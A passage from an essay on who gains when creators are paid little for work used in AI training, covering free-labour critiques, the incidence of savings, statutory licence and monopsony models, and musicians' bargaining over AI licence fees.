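The best reason for optimism is what happened in music after Napster. Revenue from recorded music collapsed, yet Lunney found no link between revenue and the number of new writers of hit songs. Fan writers also learn without an employer, from readers' comments. But while a teenager can learn to write songs in a bedroom, a sound recordist learns on film sets, usually as somebody's assistant, and the film industry has lost the most jobs.

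## Who gains when creators are paid little

Suppose people kept writing, drawing and recording as much as ever without pay, and the public got plenty of art. Some critics would still object, because they want to know who ends up with the money that creators no longer receive. Their critique has four steps:

1. Creators' work has value for other people.
2. When creators earn little from it, that value stays with someone else.
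3. That someone is mostly a platform or an AI developer, not the public.
4. "They would do it anyway" therefore justifies a transfer from creators to firms.

In *Human remixes pay creatives, AI just pays shareholders*, Bahl and Rose (2026) complain mainly about the third step. They point out that Disney still pays artists when it reworks an old legend, but when AI produces the work, the benefit goes to the people behind the technology.

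The first step is hard to dispute, even for AI training. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, cites evidence that language models answer questions about copyrighted books better if their training included those books. Most of the disagreement is about the second and third steps.

### Work that people enjoy and companies profit from

The critique is older than generative AI. In the 1990s, volunteers hosted chat rooms for America Online (AOL), then a leading internet provider. Terranova (2003), in *Free Labor*, reports that in 1996 more than 30,000 of them were helping AOL bring in at least $7 million a month, or about $230 a month per volunteer. AOL's paid staff and equipment also helped earn this money, so each volunteer's contribution was worth less than that, but surely more than nothing. In 1999, seven volunteers asked the US Department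 of Labor to investigate whether AOL owed them back wages.

Terranova describes this kind of work as both "enjoyed and exploited". She means that people can love what they do while a company takes advantage of them, so their enjoyment doesn't settle whether the arrangement is fair. She adds that free labour isn't always exploited. Members of early online communities worked for the pleasure of each other's company, and often nobody made money from their work.

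She also argues that commercial culture encourages people to do free work and then wears them out through burnout and low pay. She rejects the idea that companies simply take from a gift economy that developed without them. If she is right, companies that rely on free work could eventually reduce its supply. But she offers little evidence of how often this happens, and most of AOL's volunteers stayed.

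A similar dispute broke out in 2011, when AOL bought the Huffington Post, a news site that published many unpaid bloggers, for $315 million. Some of the bloggers called a boycott and sued. According to *In Search of the Lost Paycheck* (Ross, 2016), the boycott had little practical effect, but the protest was much louder than any over the earlier sales of YouTube and Flickr, whose users had also supplied the content for free. Defenders of the site said that bloggers were getting exposure. Exposure is worth something to a writer who hopes it will lead to paid work, but less if other editors also start offering it instead of a fee.

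Some economists and technologists have extended the critique to everything people do online. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier proposed in a 2013 book that internet companies pay people for their data. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff, Lanier and colleagues (2018) argue in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that treating data as free distributes the gains unequally and gives people less reason to supply good data. Lanier and Weyl call this a missing market, because something valuable changes hands without a price.

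The comparison with labour seems strained for a person who clicks on a search result, but it is much more apt for an illustrator who spent ten hours on a drawing. Both have the same weak bargaining position, because an AI company would notice if a million illustrators withdrew their pictures from a training dataset, but not if one did. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues therefore want a labour movement for data, as well as more competition and regulation.

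In *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), Rebecca Giblin and Cory Doctorow argue that even creators with strong legal rights often earn little because of monopsony, the domination of a market by one or a few buyers. Their examples, as summarized in Overland's *Freeing the arts from the markets* (2023), include Amazon's power over book publishers, which leaves novelists who dislike the terms with almost no alternative.

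Doctorow concludes that giving creators more copyright won't help. In Pluralistic's *What is Chokepoint Capitalism?* (2022), he compares it to giving extra lunch money to a child whom bullies rob every morning. Suppose a new law gives authors the right to charge for AI training, and the right is worth $500 a book. If a publisher's standard contract gives it every right in the book, and the author has no better offer, the publisher can take the new right and the $500 without raising the advance.

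This is a good warning, but it doesn't show that the bullies always get everything, since a famous author can refuse the clause. Doctorow also says on the blog Pluralistic that creators' earnings shrank while copyright expanded and the industry's profits grew. But many other things changed over the same period, including the number of people trying to live from art, so the new rights may still have done some good. Money can also reach artists without passing through a powerful buyer, as Ireland's basic income does.

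### Who ends up with the difference

Economists use "incidence" to mean who ends up with a loss or gain, which may not be whoever first pays or receives the money. Suppose a music service charges $10 a month and passes $6 of it to musicians, and the musicians then agree to supply their music for nothing.

| | Monthly price | Musicians get | Service keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 | $6 | $4 |
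| Musicians' pay stops and competition cuts the price | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| Musicians' pay stops and the price falls partway | $7 | $0 | $7 |
| Musicians' pay stops and the price stays the same | $10 | $0 | $10 |

Musicians lose $6 in all three cases. If rivals force the service to cut its price to $4, subscribers get the whole $6 and the critique's third step is false. If the price stays at $10, the service keeps the $6 and the critics are right. The lower price also lets people subscribe who would pay $5 but not $10, and they gain without anyone else losing money.

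The table assumes that musicians keep making equally good music. If the best ones quit, subscribers could be worse off even at $4.

Archive of Our Own is close to the case in the second row. Because it is a non-profit, almost all the value of its unpaid stories goes to readers and the writers themselves, whereas on FanLib some would have gone to investors. But an archive can't fully control who benefits, since an AI company may be able to copy the same stories.

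When an art site earns money from advertising and commissions, viewers and illustrators can gain as well as the site, so the site's accounts alone would be misleading. Suppose 10,000 people look at an unpaid drawing of a dragon, and advertisers pay the site $2 per thousand views, or $20. If the average viewer would have paid one cent to see the drawing, viewers together get $100 of enjoyment for free. They get most of the value, even though the site receives all the advertising money. If one of them then hires the illustrator for $200 and the site takes 10%, the illustrator gains too.

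The illustrator might still reasonably want part of the $20. The claim to a share seems stronger if the site is very profitable than if the $20 barely covers its servers.

AI training is harder to assess because it is hard to isolate the value of one drawing among billions of others, but creators have clearly received little of what AI companies spend. Peukert cites estimates that staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models, and that almost all the rest went on hardware and energy. These estimates don't include a separate cost for data. By September 2025, AI companies had signed deals worth at least $300 million with news publishers, book authors and other owners of content, but most creators had no deal. Whether the savings from paying creators little went to AI companies or their customers depends on how strongly the companies compete.

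AI training can also hurt creators in a way the first two cases don't, because people can use the trained model to produce competing work.

### Are AI users getting the gain?

The best reply to the critics is that AI companies have been passing most of the benefit to their users. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has been falling about 13-fold a year. Answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

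OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also loses a great deal of money, so the company itself is not yet profiting from unpaid training data. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), it reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. On that measure, customers paid for slightly less than half of what the company spent, and investors covered the rest.

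Peukert cites a study in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis offered people real money to give up AI for a while. From this they estimated that consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, was about $97 billion a year in the United States, compared with $7 billion in revenue for the industry. Those figures are from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI alone now earns more than $7 billion in a quarter worldwide, so the ratio may have changed a lot. But unless the estimate of users' gain was far too high, companies were not getting most of the value at the time.

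Peukert concludes that if AI companies owed creators a royalty, users would pay most of it. If that is right, users are also the main beneficiaries of free training today. Critics can't easily argue both that AI companies keep the savings from free training and that they would pass the cost of a royalty on to customers. Falling prices are less direct evidence of who gains, because AI became cheaper mainly through better methods and chips, and prices might have fallen nearly as fast if companies had paid for every book.

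The critics reply that today's prices won't last. Investors accept losses because they expect profits later. If most AI companies fail or merge, the survivors could raise their prices, and by then many of the illustrators who might have offered an alternative will have found other jobs. The public would then have gained only temporarily from a permanent loss to creators. Giblin and Doctorow describe large firms in the creative industries that became dominant in part by buying their competitors.

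This could happen, but several companies now sell similar models, and others offer theirs as free downloads. A company that tried to charge $10 for a $4 service would quickly lose customers. For now, the third step of the critique looks mostly wrong about AI, though it looks more plausible for markets that one company already dominates.

The people who gain from cheap AI are also not always the people who want art. Much of the $97 billion presumably comes from help with emails, homework and code. Readers seem to have gained little from AI books so far. A music lover who never uses AI gains nothing from its low price, but loses out if a favourite band quits.

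### Paying for old work and paying for new work

Fairness and incentives are separate reasons to pay creators, and they often call for different payments. On fairness grounds, an AI company that used a person's work to build a valuable product owes that person something, even if the payment has no effect on what anyone does next. Incentives justify a payment only if it leads to work that would not otherwise exist.

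An AI company might pay creators because it is fair or because payment encourages new work. Only fairness could justify paying for a novel published in 1998, since no payment today will cause someone to write a book that already exists. The same applies to a nurse who will post fan fiction next year, paid or not. Both reasons apply to an illustrator who is about to quit, since payment might keep them working.

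"They would do it anyway" therefore addresses only one of the two reasons for paying creators. As Liebowitz argued about copyright, we don't normally cut other workers' pay to the least they would accept.

The two reasons overlap a little. A creator who sees that nobody paid for the last book will expect the same for the next one. Unsplash's photographers posted less after the site gave away a dataset of pictures they had already taken. Money from an old book can also pay its author's rent while they write another.

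The largest payment so far is mainly for past conduct. In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, before legal fees and any share for publishers. The case was about how the company got the books, so the $3,000 is not a price for training AI on one. *Market Design for AI* explains that the judge had ruled it fair use to train on books Anthropic had bought, but had treated copies downloaded from pirate sites differently. Copyhype, a copyright blog, likewise cites a news report that the settlement rested on charges of illegal downloading.

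If an AI company bought one new copy of each of those 500,000 books for $15, it would spend $7.5 million, or 0.5% of the settlement. Each author would get the usual royalty on one sale, perhaps a dollar or two, or nothing if the company bought a used copy instead. Under that ruling, the settlement gives companies a strong reason not to pirate books but little reason to pay authors more for new ones, though other courts may rule differently.

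Bahl and Rose instead suggest a payment to support future work. Companies that offer AI-generated design, music or voiceovers would pay a levy to firms that hire people to do such work. This would help an illustrator find a job, but it wouldn't help an author whose old novel is in a training dataset, or anyone who works alone and unpaid.

### A royalty set by law

Peukert also wants payments to encourage new works, because payment can't increase the stock of existing ones. AI needs a flow of new works because old data goes stale, sometimes quickly. In one experiment, personalised news recommendations lost all their advantage after a day and a half without fresh data about the reader. Novels presumably go stale much more slowly.

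His preferred scheme is a statutory licence. AI companies could train on any work without asking, but would have to pay a percentage of their sales into a fund for creators. A public authority would set the percentage just high enough to keep new works coming. Peukert compares this with a market in which AI companies must negotiate a licence with each owner. His example gives these annual gains, in billions of dollars:

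| | AI users | AI companies | Creators, after the cost of new works | Total, after administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 | 98.8 |
| Negotiated licences, equal bargaining power | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | 84.6 |

If AI can train on creative work without a royalty, people create less and AI gets worse, leaving a total of $79.8 billion. If creators can also opt out of training, the total falls to $73.9 billion. Peukert stresses that the numbers illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice.

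The table shows that paying creators fairly can be very different from paying them enough to make new works. Under the statutory licence, creators receive about $2.2 billion but spend nearly all of it on making new works, so they end up only $3 million better off. Under negotiated licences they gain more than $32 billion, mostly at users' expense. Someone who thinks AI companies owe creators a share of the value will find the $3 million gain far too small, while someone who only wants enough new works will find the larger gain wasteful.

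The royalty in this example is also larger than Peukert's word "modest" suggests. Creators get $2.2 billion and AI companies get $2.3 billion, which implies that creators get about half of the companies' sales.

The model assumes that people would make some works without pay, so the fund has to cover only the cost of additional works. The more works people would make without pay, the less creators as a group receive. That makes sense if the only aim is to get more works, but critics object to this result.

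It is also difficult to direct the money only to people who would otherwise stop. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 illustrators would carry on without payment and 100 would stop unless they received $1,000 a year. If the fund could identify the 100, it would need $100,000. But all 1,000 have a reason to say they are about to quit, so it would probably have to pay everyone, at a cost of $1 million. Peukert's fund is only just large enough to cover the cost of the extra works, so in practice it might need to be much bigger.

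The calculation includes only what a new novel adds to AI, not the pleasure it gives readers. Including that pleasure would strengthen the case for paying authors, possibly by a lot. Peukert also finds that setting the royalty slightly too high does less harm than setting it slightly too low, which is another reason for a generous royalty.

### When one buyer sets the price

A simpler proposal is to make AI companies ask permission and let creators charge what they can. *Market Design for AI* models this and finds that it fails too, especially for creators whose work is most original. The buyer has too much power, which is the problem Giblin and Doctorow describe.

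Suppose a photographer takes pictures unlike anyone else's, and each hour of work is worth $40 to the only AI company in the market. To make up for the effort and lost free time, the photographer needs about $1 for the first hour each week, $20 for the twentieth and $40 for the fortieth. At $20 an hour, the photographer works 20 hours a week.

| Hourly pay | Hours a week | Company's gain | Photographer's gain | Total gain |
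|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | 10 | $300 | $50 | $350 |
| $20 | 20 | $400 | $200 | $600 |
| $30 | 30 | $300 | $450 | $750 |
| $40 | 40 | $0 | $800 | $800 |

The total gain is largest at 40 hours, but the company does best by offering $20 and getting 20. In symbols, if an hour is worth v and the hth hour costs c × h, the company chooses h to maximise

vh − ch²

The answer is h = v/2c, half of the best level, v/c.

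Creators who make similar work lose less of their incentive. In a large market of similar creators, effort falls only to about 79% of the best level. If twenty reporters cover the same speech, an AI company needs roughly one good account of it and would save little by underpaying for that account. The reporters don't necessarily earn more than the photographer, because the best level of effort from each of them was low to begin with.

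Free use fails in the first row of the table because the model assumes that people who earn nothing do no work. That is false for many creators, including fan writers and the illustrators on Pixiv. Suppose instead that the photographer enjoys the work enough to do 15 hours a week for free. Free use then gives the company $600 worth of pictures a week. If the company has to pay, its best offer is now $12.50 an hour rather than $20. The photographer works 27.5 hours a week for about $344, while someone who enjoyed the work less would have earned $400 for 20 hours. A powerful buyer can therefore pay less to people who love their work.

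The assumption of a single buyer matters just as much. If two companies wanted the same photographs, they would bid the price up towards $40. Real AI companies compete for some material, so the shortfall is probably smaller than in the model.

*Market Design for AI* also suggests that the problem could get worse. As AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more, so their work becomes more alike and less useful for training. If the company can't tell original work from imitation, it offers everyone the same low price, and the most original creators leave. This result is theoretical, but it fits the worry that AI will run short of fresh human work.

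The proposed remedy is an organisation that bargains for all creators together and charges in two parts. In the example, the company could pay $40 an hour and get a fixed refund of $400 a week. The photographer would work 40 hours, because they would still earn $40 for each extra hour, and would end up $400 better off instead of $200. The company would gain $400, as it did when it paid $20 an hour, and there would be twice as many new photographs.

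To set these payments, the organisation would need to know how original each person's work is, how much effort it took and what else the person could be doing. *Market Design for AI* assumes that the organisation knows all this, and offers the scheme as a benchmark, not a finished policy. Prices would also get harder to set over time. A novel's sales to readers are now a guide to its value, but if AI companies became the main customers for new writing, the organisation would have no outside price to copy.

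### Dividing the money

Any payment for training data has to be split among thousands or millions of people. The stock-image company Shutterstock pays its contributors from a fund, in proportion to how much each supplies. Under such a rule, someone who generates 10,000 pictures with AI gets a hundred times as much as a photographer who takes 100 good ones. Chaimanowong (2026) warns in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* that payment by volume may fill a site with AI pictures unless the site can detect them reliably.

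Paying people according to how much their work influences what the AI produces would be fairer, but it is very hard. One method measures how much a model improves when each contributor's work is added to every possible combination of the others' work. With only 20 contributors there are more than a million combinations, and in principle each needs its own trained model. Researchers have found shortcuts, but they still disagree about how to measure influence and convert it into payments.

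Chaimanowong proposes that a platform share some of its revenue with certain creators, chosen without checking who used AI. In his model, this encourages people to make valuable work by hand, and the platform's profit rises because its audience gets more variety. Platforms may still prefer to pay nothing. In a model by Luo and colleagues, which Chaimanowong cites, creators do better with compensation, but the platform earns most when it pays them nothing.

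In music, the dispute is about whether musicians get any of the money. Record companies first sued AI developers for copying recordings, then began to settle and sell the developers licences. In October 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, launched a campaign called Human Made, Human Paid. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), a post on a site that campaigns for artists, reports that the union wants musicians to have the right to refuse AI uses of their performances, receive credit for them and share in the licence fees. The union's president, Tino Gagliardi, said that labels "cannot pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry". The union was due to resume talks with the three major labels and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November.

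The labels' history with streaming gives musicians reason to worry. Streaming services licensed whole catalogues, which made it hard for any one artist to claim a share of the deal. *How Artists and Fans Became Powerless* (McGlynn, 2026) describes a leaked contract under which Lady Gaga's label owed her nothing from licences covering its entire catalogue. Spotify gave the major labels a combined 18% of the company, according to *Copyright Kills Competition*, an advocacy article. In 2015 the company behind the singer Carrie Underwood's records alleged in court that Sony had accepted a stake in Spotify instead of pushing for higher royalties, but the court rejected that part of the claim.

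AI licences could weaken musicians' position further. Streaming services count how often people play each song, but it is hard to measure how much one guitarist's recordings contributed to an AI model. Doctorow argues on Pluralistic that even a law against unlicensed training wouldn't help artists. He points out that when film studios sued the image generator Midjourney, the head of the record labels' trade association responded by praising partnerships with AI companies. Under such a law, a label could sell permission to train on its recordings and keep the fee.

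Musicians may have some rights that labels can't sell. The Trichordist argues that owning a recording doesn't give a label the right to license the performer's voice or identity, which matters if AI can imitate a particular singer. According to Peukert, a separate legal study for the European Parliament recommends another solution, a right to payment that creators can't sign away. With that right, the publisher in the earlier example could no longer demand the author's $500 as a condition of the contract, though it might offer a lower advance.

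Collective bargaining makes that kind of response harder, because a label can easily replace one session violinist who asks for a share of AI money, but not every session violinist at once. The union can't bargain for a teenager who posts songs online without a label or contract, even though an AI company may have used those songs too.
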